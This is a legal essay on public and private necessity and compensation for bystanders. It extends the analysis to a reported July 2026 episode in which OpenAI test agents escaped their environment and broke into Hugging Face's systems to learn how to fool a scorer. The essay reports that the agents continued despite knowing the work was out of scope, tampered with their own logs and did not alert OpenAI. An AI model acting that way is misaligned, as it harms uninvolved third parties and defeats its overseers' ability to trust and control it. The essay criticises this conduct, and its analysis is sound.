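On the evening of 21 August 2014, Jake Roper got out of his cell at the Don Dale Youth Detention Centre in Darwin, entered an enclosed exercise yard and started breaking windows. According to the High Court of Australia's *Binsaris v Northern Territory* (2020), staff could not persuade him to stop, and he sprayed prison officers with powder from a fire extinguisher. The Director of Correctional Services wanted to distract him with a dog, but Roper had damaged the lock on the door. The Director then authorised CS gas, a form of tear gas, and Roper gave in after about ten bursts.

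The gas also reached four detainees locked in cells beside the yard. Two had been smashing up their cell and chipping off concrete to throw at staff, while the other two were playing cards. All four sued the Northern Territory for battery, the tort of deliberately applying force to someone's body without consent or lawful authority. They lost in two lower courts, but all five High Court judges decided in their favour.

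Four of the judges relied on the wording of local statutes. The device that sprays CS gas is a prohibited weapon in the Northern Territory. Prison officers may use one in a prison, but a youth detention centre is not a prison, so these officers acted unlawfully however serious the emergency was.

Justice Gageler read the statutes differently and thought the officers had the powers of police, which allowed them to use reasonably necessary force on Roper. He also accepted the trial judge's finding that gas was the least dangerous way to stop Roper. If Roper had sued over the gas, he would have lost. But the trial judge had not found that Roper was a danger to the other four, and the officers knew the gas would reach those four too. Gageler concluded that an officer's power to use force on a wrongdoer is no defence to a claim by a bystander whom the officer knowingly harms to protect somebody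 else.

Gageler counted all four as bystanders, even the two who had damaged their cell, because by then they were locked in and the confrontation was between Roper and the staff. He contrasted them with a woman in an 1864 Irish case who lost her claim against a policeman for removing a sectarian emblem from her clothes. She was provoking the violence that the policeman prevented, and she would have suffered worse harm if he had left her alone. Gageler also made an exception for minor contact, such as police moving people aside to get through a crowd.

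Gageler cited the draft *Restatement*'s sections on bystanders, but found that the American idea of an incomplete privilege had "no direct utility". His result is still close to the result in *Vincent*. A court would not have ordered the officers to hold back the gas, but the Territory owed damages afterwards. The main difference is that he called exposing the four detainees to the gas a tort, while an American lawyer might call it a permitted act that requires compensation.

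The four waited until June 2026 for a final figure, when the High Court of Australia awarded them between A$70,000 and A$100,000 each in *Austral v Northern Territory* (2026). Each award included A$50,000 in exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer instead of compensating the victim. A trial judge had set that part at A$200,000, and a lower appeal court had removed it. Gageler's reasoning in 2020 supports the compensation but not the punishment, since he thought the officers had made a reasonable and necessary choice.

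### A house in the path of a fire

The traditional American rule on public necessity comes from cases about fires. On Christmas Eve 1849, John Geary, the alcalde (chief magistrate) of San Francisco, had a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading through the city. The owners sued him, saying they could have saved more of their goods if he had left the house standing. They won at trial, but in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) the California Supreme Court reversed, holding that a person who destroys a house in good faith and under apparent necessity, to stop a fire from spreading, is not personally liable to the owner. The court left any compensation to the legislature.

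The judges also found that the fire would have consumed the house anyway. The owners were therefore in much the same position as Mouse, whose casket would have sunk with the barge. They had a stronger claim for the goods, because they might have carried some out in time, but the court rejected that too.

*Surocco* gives limited support to a city that refuses to pay for a house its police have wrecked. The owners sued Geary himself, so the judges decided whether an official should pay out of his own pocket, not whether the city should pay. Also, a house with a fugitive inside, unlike one in the path of a fire, would usually survive if the police stayed away.

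### Police and someone else's house

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. State constitutions have similar clauses, and some also cover property that the government damages or destroys.

In 1986 a suspect running from the Minneapolis police hid in Harriet Wegner's house, and officers fired tear gas and flash-bang grenades into it. She put her losses at about $71,000. Her insurer paid only part of that, and the city refused to pay anything. In *Wegner v. Milwaukee Mutual Insurance Co.* (1991), the Minnesota Supreme Court, which had decided *Vincent* 81 years earlier, held that the city had to compensate her. The judges did not think it mattered whether the police had acted reasonably. They decided that one innocent homeowner should not bear the whole cost of something done for the public. They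 added that the officers should not have to pay.

The same dispute in Texas took almost six years. In July 2020 an armed fugitive held a 15-year-old girl hostage in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney while Baker was away. According to *Appeals Court Upholds Ruling That City Must Compensate Innocent Woman* (2026), an account by her lawyers at the Institute for Justice, the police drove an armoured vehicle over her fence, fired tear gas through the windows and blasted down the doors. A jury put the damage at $59,656.59, made up of $44,555.76 for the house and $15,100.83 for her belongings.

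The city appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. It wanted a rule that damage done under the police power, the government's general authority to protect public safety, never counts as a taking. The Texas Lawbook reports that the judges declined to adopt that rule. They still ruled against Baker in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), because they found an exception for damage that is objectively necessary, in an active emergency, to prevent imminent harm to people. Harvard Law School's *No regulatory taking when property is destroyed by police* (2024) describes this result as the majority approach and notes that the judges based it partly on history and tradition.

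Baker lost because she had never accused the police of doing anything unnecessary. The necessity exception therefore gives the next owner a reason to argue that the officers used too much gas or should have waited longer. A city that wants to protect its officers from second-guessing might do better to pay people like Baker without contesting their claims.

Two Fifth Circuit judges wanted the full court to rehear *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024). In their dissent, they called the exception "novel" and quoted a 1960 Supreme Court decision that the Fifth Amendment bars government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should bear.

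Baker then turned to the Texas Constitution, which covers property "taken, damaged, or destroyed". In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let her claim the same sum under that clause, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the award in May in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2026). The Fifth Circuit followed a 1980 Texas case about a house that the Houston police had destroyed to recapture three escaped convicts. In that case, the Texas Supreme Court held that innocent owners were entitled to compensation, without saying that the police were wrong to destroy the house. It accepted that a great public calamity, such as war or pestilence, might excuse a city from paying.

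Owners who rely on the US Constitution are still losing. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) describes two of them. In 2022 police in South Bend, Indiana, fired 30 tear gas canisters into Amy Hadley's home while looking for a man they wrongly believed was using her internet connection. He had never been there. The Seventh Circuit applied the rule that the Fifth Circuit had rejected, so she got nothing. That rule is hard to defend in her case because the police had the wrong house.

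The other owner, Carlos Pena, had a printing shop in Los Angeles. A fugitive barricaded himself inside, and after 13 hours the police fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, door, roof and windows. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the Ninth Circuit denied Pena payment because the police action was necessary.

On 19 October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear either case. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that it was still an "open question" whether any of the lower courts' approaches fit the Court's precedents.

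Inversecondemnation's *SWAT takings* reports that a month earlier, the Georgia Supreme Court had rejected an automatic exemption under the state constitution. According to Capitol Beat, police aircraft had flown so low over a licensed hemp farm that the wash from their rotors and propellers did an estimated $37,000 of damage.

| Owner | Loss | Constitution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wegner (1991) | About $71,000 | Minnesota | City must pay |
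| Baker (2023) | $59,656.59 | United States | No payment, because the damage was necessary |
| Hadley (2025) | At least $16,000 | United States | No payment, because the police power is exempt |
| Pena (2025) | About $60,000 | United States | No payment, because the damage was necessary |
| Baker (2026) | $59,656.59 | Texas | City must pay |
| Hemp farm (2026) | About $37,000 | Georgia | State has no automatic exemption |

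### Does the officer pay, or the treasury?

The case for payment is easiest to see when the award is divided among residents. McKinney has roughly 200,000, so Baker's award comes to about 30 cents each. An owner who lived in the city would pay that share too, much as the owner of jettisoned cargo bears a share of the loss under general average. National Review's *When the Police Wreck Your Home by Mistake* (2024) compares the cost to that of parks and schools, which all taxpayers share. Simons also suggests that public necessity should perhaps carry a duty to compensate.

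Private insurance is not a reliable substitute, because policies often exclude damage by the government. Hadley's insurance covered only part of her loss, and Pena's covered none of his.

The main argument against making officials pay for the damage they do is that they will hesitate when they ought to act. In *Respublica v. Sparhawk*, a Pennsylvania case from 1788, the court repeated a story about the Great Fire of London in which the Lord Mayor refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down, for fear of liability for trespass, and half the city burned.

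That is a good reason not to charge the Lord Mayor, but it doesn't show that London should not have paid. In *Binsaris*, Gageler said that the common law gave officers a defence of public necessity partly because they used to be personally liable for torts they committed on duty. Since the late twentieth century, every Australian state and territory has passed laws that make the government liable, in some places instead of the officer. He thought judges should take account of this change.

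American practice is similar, even though the officer is often the named defendant. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid about 99.98 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against police. An officer outside Baker's house therefore had little reason to consider the cost of damaging her doors.

But money that the officer doesn't pay may not make anyone more careful either. *National Review* argues that police agencies have less reason to show restraint when they don't have to pay. In a later article on police budgets, Schwartz reports the common belief that judgments usually come from a city's general funds and cost the police department nothing. If that is right, making the city pay would compensate Baker without changing what the police do, unless the city passed some of the cost on to the department.

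Suppose the police can end a standoff tonight with tear gas that does $60,000 of damage, or wait until morning and spend $5,000 on overtime. Nobody is in more danger if they wait. If the department pays for the overtime but not the damage, its chief has a reason to use the gas tonight. The chief will wait if both come out of the department's budget. When a hostage's life is at risk, neither sum should matter, and few chiefs are likely to let a hostage die to save $60,000. A very small department might be an exception, so the city could sensibly cap what the department pays for any one incident and cover the rest from general funds.

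A government can refuse to pay even when it can afford to. The Institute for Justice's *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026) finds that this happens often. The institute represents owners in these disputes, so it is not neutral, but the sums in the table are small for a city. Legislatures can also cancel a debt. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate*, which Gageler cited, the House of Lords held that the British government owed compensation for property it had lawfully destroyed in wartime to keep it from the enemy. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, so the company received no compensation.

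### A private agent with a public purpose

Private individuals can also plead public necessity, so an agent whose principal does valuable work may be tempted to use that defense to avoid paying. Suppose the power fails at a vaccine manufacturer. To keep a batch cold, the night manager takes a generator from the café next door and burns it out, which costs the café's owner $3,000. The company refuses to pay, arguing that vaccines protect everyone.

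Lewis & Clark Law School's *Necessity*, a teaching handout, limits the defence to preventing "an imminent disaster to the community". Losing one batch is normally a business loss, however useful the product is. Most companies sell something the public wants, and the shipowner in *Vincent* could have argued that Duluth needed its cargo. The vaccine company is also paid for what it makes, so it can treat the generator as a production cost and recover some of that cost from its customers, who are the people the vaccine protects.

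Calling this public necessity would also leave the café owner worse off than Baker. The defence would defeat a claim against the company, and the constitutional clauses that helped Baker and Wegner apply only to governments. The café owner also has no say in how the company behaves, whereas city residents can at least vote against a council that refuses to pay for damage to their homes.

The company would have a much better argument if an epidemic had reached the town and this was the only batch available. The manager should then take the generator, and under the traditional rule the café owner might get nothing. That would be unfair, because the café owner gained no more from the vaccine than anyone else in town. The company could reasonably ask the town to share the cost, but it should pay the café owner for the generator before the town answers.

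## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into another company's computers to do better on a test. Unlike the night manager who took the café's generator to save a batch of vaccine, they were not responding to an emergency.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It gave them a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym and switched off some of the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The agents got out of OpenAI's closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test, had not caused any danger and had not agreed to bear any costs, so it was fully a bystander, unlike Mouse or the dock owners at Duluth.

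### What the intrusion cost Hugging Face

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's investigation found the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part.

Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the credentials the company's services use. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face later found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets.

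Hugging Face staff fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police. They also used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what had happened. The commercial models they tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. The intrusion also created work for Hugging Face's users, who were even further removed from the test, because the company advised them to replace their access tokens. It apologised to them for any disruption five days before anyone announced whose agents were responsible.

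OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini reports that an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence the next day that its own agents had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July and published a longer report on 26 August.

### The conditions of necessity

A court considering necessity would ask whether the danger was imminent, whether the defendant had lawful alternatives, whether the response was proportionate and whether the defendant had caused the danger, and the agents fail on all four.

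Nobody was in danger, and if the agents had stopped, they would have left some problems unsolved and received a lower score. The courier with the display panels at least risked losing his principal a $5,000 booking. OpenAI would have lost nothing from an honest low score, because the test was meant to find out what the models could do.

The models could lawfully have worked on the problems in the permitted way and left unfinished any they couldn't solve. The experts who built ExploitGym suspected that a few of the problems were impossible. OpenAI found that its models had reached the same conclusion and that this seems to have led them to cheat. But an agent that believes a task is impossible can report that, and in a test the report is useful.

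The intrusion fails even the Model Penal Code's proportionality test, which requires only that an act avoid a greater harm than it causes, because there was no harm to avoid. A score obtained by cheating would have misled the principal, OpenAI, so success would probably have made it worse off too.

The last condition depends on why the agents wanted to get in. OpenAI at first thought they were after the test's solutions. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to study the agents' behaviour, concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. By their account, the agents already had a way to produce an answer for any problem, but expected the scorer to notice that they had not solved it properly. If that is right, the only difficulty the agents faced was one they had created by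 cheating.

The intrusion's usefulness to the public is not a good defense of it. Society has an interest in knowing how dangerous these models are, and OpenAI's announcement drew lessons from the episode for people who defend computer systems. But an experiment on computers whose owners had agreed to it would have been just as informative. The vaccine company could not call its lost batch a public disaster, and the lessons learned from a break-in are an even weaker justification.

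The take-and-pay rule would allow the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems for the sake of a test score, as long as OpenAI paid for the clean-up. This is a strange result, because a company might reasonably want a say in who reads its customers' data, and being paid afterwards doesn't give it one.

### What the principal wanted

OpenAI did not want its agents to do this, and some of them seem to have understood that. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, though most carried on. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". So the agents cannot rely on reasonable mistake, which protected Sharpe when he burned the heather, because they made no factual mistake that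 would excuse them.

The obedience rule would therefore have prohibited the intrusion too, but only because the agents went beyond OpenAI's wishes, not because they harmed Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told them to break in, the rule would have required it. The rule also depends on clear instructions. OpenAI had asked its models to find advanced ways of attacking computer systems, and according to Forlini, its August report did not include the exact prompt. An agent that read such a task literally might have concluded that it was allowed to attack any computer. A rule that protects bystanders for their own sake would have prohibited the intrusion whatever the prompt was.

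One agent did show some restraint of that kind, declining to delete or reboot Hugging Face's equipment because of "huge ethical risks". This was better than nothing, but the agent was still intruding because it went on using the access it had.

The agents could have asked OpenAI more easily than a worker could wake an employer during a warehouse fire. Investigators found that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another considered alerting the company, and they found none that did. The agents sometimes asked each other what was allowed instead, but this was a weak check because they were all working on the same test and some had already decided to cheat.

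The agents' silence also affected payment. They did not record the damage and report it to Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Hugging Face had nothing like the sworn account a ship's master gives of a jettison, so it had to work out what had happened from its own records, and for several days it could not have billed anyone.

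### Repair without payment

To repair the harm, OpenAI joined Hugging Face's forensic investigation and contributed to that company's account of the attack. It also gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence under a restricted programme, shut down the research prototype involved, and notified other services whose accounts the agents had used. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for the collaboration in a statement that OpenAI published.

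Delangue soon made two more requests of OpenAI, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. He asked it to release the full records of what the agents did, so that researchers could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, which the Hugging Face community would use to build cyber defences. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither. It later gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, which partly meets the first request.

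As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of OpenAI paying Hugging Face anything, though the companies may have settled privately.

The $100 million would not have been compensation in the ordinary sense. The necessity-and-pay rule would cover the cost of staff time, specialists and rebuilt machines, and neither company seems to have published a figure for those losses. Bazargan-Forward distinguished a hospital from payment for a particular person's house, and computing power for a whole community is more like the hospital. So is access to OpenAI's models, which may well help Hugging Face resist another attack but does not reimburse it for the July intrusion.

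Even full payment would not have justified the intrusion. Unlike the shipowner in *Vincent*, OpenAI would be paying for a wrong. Hugging Face could accept the money, or decline to ask for it, without agreeing that the agents had any right to be in its systems.

### Who could be liable

AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars a developer whose agents ignored its wishes from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, were responsible. The law applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its central provision, under which it is no defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

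The law removes one defence but does not create a new claim. Someone suing OpenAI must still show that it was careless or broke some other rule, and OpenAI can still dispute that it could have foreseen the harm. The change matters to bystanders because Ploof could at least have sued Putnam's caretaker if the caretaker had acted only for himself, whereas someone harmed by an AI agent acting only for itself would have nobody to sue. It is also hard to see passing the test as the agents' own purpose, since OpenAI had set the test.

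A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, relied on AB 316 when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer access law and of unfair business practices. The group says the incident diverted its own staff and resources. It wants an injunction to stop further intrusions, which would not reimburse Hugging Face for its costs. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

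The computer-access claim has a problem that AB 316 may not solve. The group alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" got into Hugging Face's systems, or was wilfully blind to it, but OpenAI's investigation found that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew they were going too far. If they had been human employees, a court might have treated their knowledge as the company's, but whether it would do so for software is much less certain, because agency law is about persons. A negligence claim avoids the problem, because a company can be careless without knowing what its agents are doing, and its failure to know may even be part of the carelessness.

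Legal scholars disagree about how to divide responsibility between the developer of an AI system and its user. OpenAI was both, so this case does not settle the question. In an invented example where the two are separate, 1,000 businesses each rent an agent from a developer, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a bystander's system and doing $20,000 of damage. On average there will be ten intrusions, costing $200,000. The developer could prevent them all by spending $50,000 on a safeguard, or each business could prevent its own agent's intrusions by spending $300 on monitoring.

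| Who must pay for the damage | Expected liability | Cost of prevention | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $200 each | $300 each | Nobody prevents the intrusions |
| Developer | $200,000 | $50,000 | Developer adds the safeguard |

That favours making the developer pay, because it can fix the problem once for everybody. But users know things that the developer doesn't. A user may have set an impossible deadline or left the agent running unchecked for a week, and if only the developer pays, users have little reason to stop doing this. The bystander is poorly placed to work out how responsible each of them is. It seems better to let the bystander claim from either, and leave the developer and user to settle their shares between themselves, much as an agent who has paid for a principal's emergency can seek reimbursement.

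The other disputed question is how foreseeable the harm was. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

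Both descriptions could be accurate. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. It would be enough to foresee that models selected for their hacking ability, with safeguards removed, might attack somebody, even without guessing that the target would be Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by saying Bonta had singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about being the only defendant, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was a surprise.

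The complaint also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure would be stronger evidence of foreseeability if it showed how many incidents happened before July.

Bonta argues that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, which is close to the bystander's case against paying for someone else's emergency. Yet the suit may do little for Hugging Face, the bystander here. According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation, the return of improperly obtained money or property, and any profits from the alleged violations. Remedies based on what OpenAI gained have the same weakness as the restitution theory of the hiker's debt, since OpenAI received none of the time or money that Hugging Face lost on repairs.

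### The European Commission's inquiries

In October the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, sent OpenAI a request for information. It sent another to Anthropic because one of its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any organisations based in the EU.

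The Commission has not opened a formal investigation of either company. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open one that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December). If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

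Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside the laboratory, where the company bears most of the risk. It is harder to defend once an experiment reaches someone else's computers, since Hugging Face had to rebuild the same machines whether the agents were a product or a prototype.

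## Rules written for machines: driverless cars, Claude and OpenAI's models

Courts judge a necessity case after the damage, when they know who suffered the loss and how large it was. People who write rules for machines have to decide beforehand. A German ethics commission did this for driverless cars, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a code of conduct for their AI models.

### The German rules for driverless cars

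The German transport ministry set up the commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. In June 2017 it published 20 rules, several of which deal with accidents that a car can no longer avoid:

- Human life comes first, so a car must damage property or hit an animal if that prevents injury to a person.
- Nobody may program a car to choose its victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
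- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The commission also thought that a real choice between one life and another depends too much on the circumstances for anyone to standardise it.

The rule about property goes further than private necessity, which would permit a driver to hit a fence to avoid a child but not oblige him to. The owner of the fence will usually be compensated, because German traffic law generally makes the keeper of a vehicle pay for damage it does, even without fault, and requires him to insure against it.

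The commission's rule about sacrifice protects bystanders. Suppose a car carrying two people is about to hit a fallen tree and can save them only by swerving onto the pavement and killing a pedestrian. The net-benefit rule favours swerving, but the commission's rule forbids it because the two people in the car chose to travel that way and the pedestrian gained nothing from their trip.

It is less obvious how a manufacturer can reduce the total number of injuries without trading some victims off against others. Suppose, using invented figures, that it can choose among three programs for its cars.

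| Program | Occupants killed each year | Pedestrians killed each year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current program | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Brakes earlier | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Swerves to protect occupants | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Braking earlier makes everyone safer, so nobody has much reason to object. Swerving saves the most lives, but it kills twice as many pedestrians as the current program to protect the people in the cars. The rule about sacrifice is a good reason to choose the program that brakes earlier, even though ten more people would die each year than if the cars swerved.

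The rule is harder to apply to people who are neither in the car nor on the pavement. A cyclist on the road takes part in traffic but creates little of the risk. A small child in the back seat of another car creates none of it and did not choose the trip.

Of the five candidate rules, the German code is closest to the necessity-and-pay rule. The code lets a car damage a stranger's property to protect people, and other laws provide for payment. Its ban on sacrificing bystanders adds the limit that *Dudley and Stephens* suggested.

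### A programmer at a desk

Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, asks whether the law of necessity could guide people who program driverless cars. The car doesn't need a defence, but if a programmer deliberately chose its behaviour, the programmer, the manufacturer or the owner may have to answer for the result and could plead necessity.

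If necessity only excused people who lose their nerve, it would not cover a programmer, who works at a desk months before the accident and is under no such pressure. But Santoni de Sio points out that English law has allowed even a killing after calm deliberation. In a 2001 case about conjoined twins, doctors expected both girls to die within six months if they stayed joined. Surgery would certainly kill the weaker twin but give the stronger one a 94 per cent chance of survival. The Court of Appeal authorised it, and one judge relied on necessity.

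Santoni de Sio finds three conditions in that decision: the weaker twin was unintentionally preventing the other from surviving, she was certain to die soon anyway, and a public authority gave permission after hearing from experts.

An invented road accident can meet the first two. An out-of-control vehicle with only a toddler aboard is about to go off a high bridge and push five other vehicles over with it. A programmer called Aisha foresaw this kind of situation and wrote her car's software to knock the toddler's vehicle off the bridge, which saves everyone else. Santoni de Sio thinks a court might acquit her of murder. She might add that she never aimed at this particular child, since she could not have known who would be in the vehicle. That could help her against a charge of intentional murder, but probably not against manslaughter.

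The story needs a car that can detect all this in a moment, and Santoni de Sio did not expect such cars any time soon. More ordinary accidents fall far short of the conditions, because a pedestrian on the pavement is not preventing anyone's survival and would otherwise have walked home safely. Santoni de Sio therefore concludes that manufacturers could not easily justify cars that intentionally and systematically target bystanders to prevent some other harm. Many laypeople seem to disagree, since surveys the paper cites found little objection to a car that kills one bystander to save several people.

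The condition about permission is the easiest for a programmer to meet, because a manufacturer has years to ask a regulator, whereas Dudley could not have consulted a judge from the dinghy. If the manufacturer would be embarrassed to submit a plan for hitting pedestrians, it should not program the car to follow that plan.

### Harm by something that has no duties

In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) is more doubtful about letting a machine decide whom to harm. We usually think that someone violates a person's right by breaching a duty to him. If a driverless car has no duties, it is not clear how a pedestrian's rights are violated when it runs him over.

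Often the answer is that the designer or the owner breached a duty. But a system may act so independently that nobody can trace the injury to a human wrong. Eggert considers three ways to deal with such a case:

- **Call it bad luck.** The pedestrian is then like someone struck by lightning. Eggert rejects this because he had a right not to be harmed, and harming him should create duties to put things right.
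- **Allow that a right can be violated without any moral agent.** Judith Thomson once defended this. It would support a claim to compensation, but critics object that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot violate anyone's rights.
- **Program the system to act as if it had duties.** Eggert replies that following a rulebook is different from knowing that one is morally constrained.

*Vincent* suggests a simpler route to compensation. The shipowner was not at fault, but he had to pay because he saved his ship at the dock owners' expense. If a delivery company's driverless van swerves into a garden wall to save its cargo, the wall's owner can make the same argument without showing that the van had a duty or that anyone programmed it badly. The argument is weaker if the van hits the wall because of a random malfunction and nobody gains.

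Eggert also raises the possibility that a harmful act that would be wrong for a person could be permissible if delegated to a machine. An employer who may not pull down a neighbour's shed could then send a machine to do it and say that nobody had breached a duty. But the employer chose to send the machine, and he ought to answer for that choice as he would if he had ordered a watchman to do it.

The claim that machines cannot recognise moral reasons is harder to make now than in 2023, because one of the agents at Hugging Face declined on ethical grounds to delete equipment. Eggert could reply that an agent can name an ethical risk without acting out of respect for somebody's rights. But it mattered a good deal to the equipment's owner that the agent left it alone, whatever the agent understood.

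### A failing disk and a stranger's server

The codes for Claude and for OpenAI's models cover many kinds of work, so it helps to put the same two requests to both.

In the first case, a user's disk is failing and will probably stop working within the hour. It holds the only copy of records that would cost $20,000 to replace. The user tells an AI agent to save them. The only place the agent can send them in time is a stranger's file-transfer server, which anyone may use up to a set limit. If the agent keeps to the limit, it will save a third of the records. If it ignores the limit, it will save all of them but knock the server offline for three hours, costing the stranger $400 in business.

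In the second request, the disk is sound. The user has promised a client the records by nine o'clock and will lose a $2,000 fee if they are late. The agent can meet the deadline only by overloading the same server.

Under section 263 of the American *Restatement*, the agent's user might have a defence for the first request, and would then owe the stranger $400. Real cases are rarely that clear, because an agent can normally rent storage within minutes, copy the most valuable files first or write to the server's owner. It also cannot tell who else is using the server, and one of those people may have an emergency too. The second request resembles the courier's shortcut across the barley, so the defence would probably fail for the same reason.

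### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its model. Anthropic trains Claude on this document but says in the post that introduced it, *Claude's new constitution*, that Claude may not always live up to it.

Anthropic mostly chose to trust Claude's judgment rather than give it clear rules, because people who write rules often fail to anticipate what happens. It kept only a short list of things that Claude must never do. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. Judges gave much the same reasons for keeping necessity narrow.

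People who are not Claude's principals get some protection. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break the safety codes that protect others. It also wants Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include not harming third parties on a principal's behalf. Read literally, that last standard would have barred Sharpe from burning the heather.

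Elsewhere, though, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh costs and benefits. Claude should consider, among other things, how likely and severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, how directly Claude would cause it, and whether it falls only on people who consented to it. Claude should be more careful about harm it does on its own initiative than on instructions, and more careful about harm it does directly than about harm that someone else freely chooses to do with its help.

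Those distinctions favour the stranger with the server. He has not agreed to anything, and Claude would be doing the damage itself. The user asked Claude only to save the records, so overloading a server would be Claude's own idea. But $20,000 is far more than $400, and the server will be working again in three hours. A careful reader could conclude that Claude should overload the server, or that it should save a third of the records and stop. Claude should probably explain the choice to the user, though it would still lack the stranger's agreement.

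The deadline case is easier because Anthropic warns Claude against convincing itself to bypass a safeguard so that it can finish a task. Anthropic would rather Claude say it can't do the task as specified. The server's limit is such a safeguard, so Claude should tell the user that the records will be late.

The distinction between instructed and uninstructed harm is more useful for assigning blame than for deciding what is permitted. If the user had typed "overload the server", he would deserve more of the blame, but the instruction would give Claude no right to the server, as with the watchman and the shed.

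Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no rule about compensating a stranger for justified damage. Anthropic wants Claude to take responsibility for its mistakes and to report its own misconduct to its principals. That covers some repair and some notice, but a justified act is not a mistake, and a report to the principals does not notify the stranger whose server was damaged.

The constitution is nearest to the net-benefit rule, with extra weight for the bystander. Unlike the necessity-and-pay rule, it does not require a serious and imminent danger before Claude burdens a stranger. A sensible model would usually reach the same answer by weighing benefits against harms, but it would have to weigh them in every case, while dealing with a user who badly wants a particular answer.

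### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its own code, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, three months after announcing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The company organised the new version around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

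Two of the other values, minimising harm and care, bear on bystanders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The server's owner is affected, and it is easy to foresee that he will lose business.

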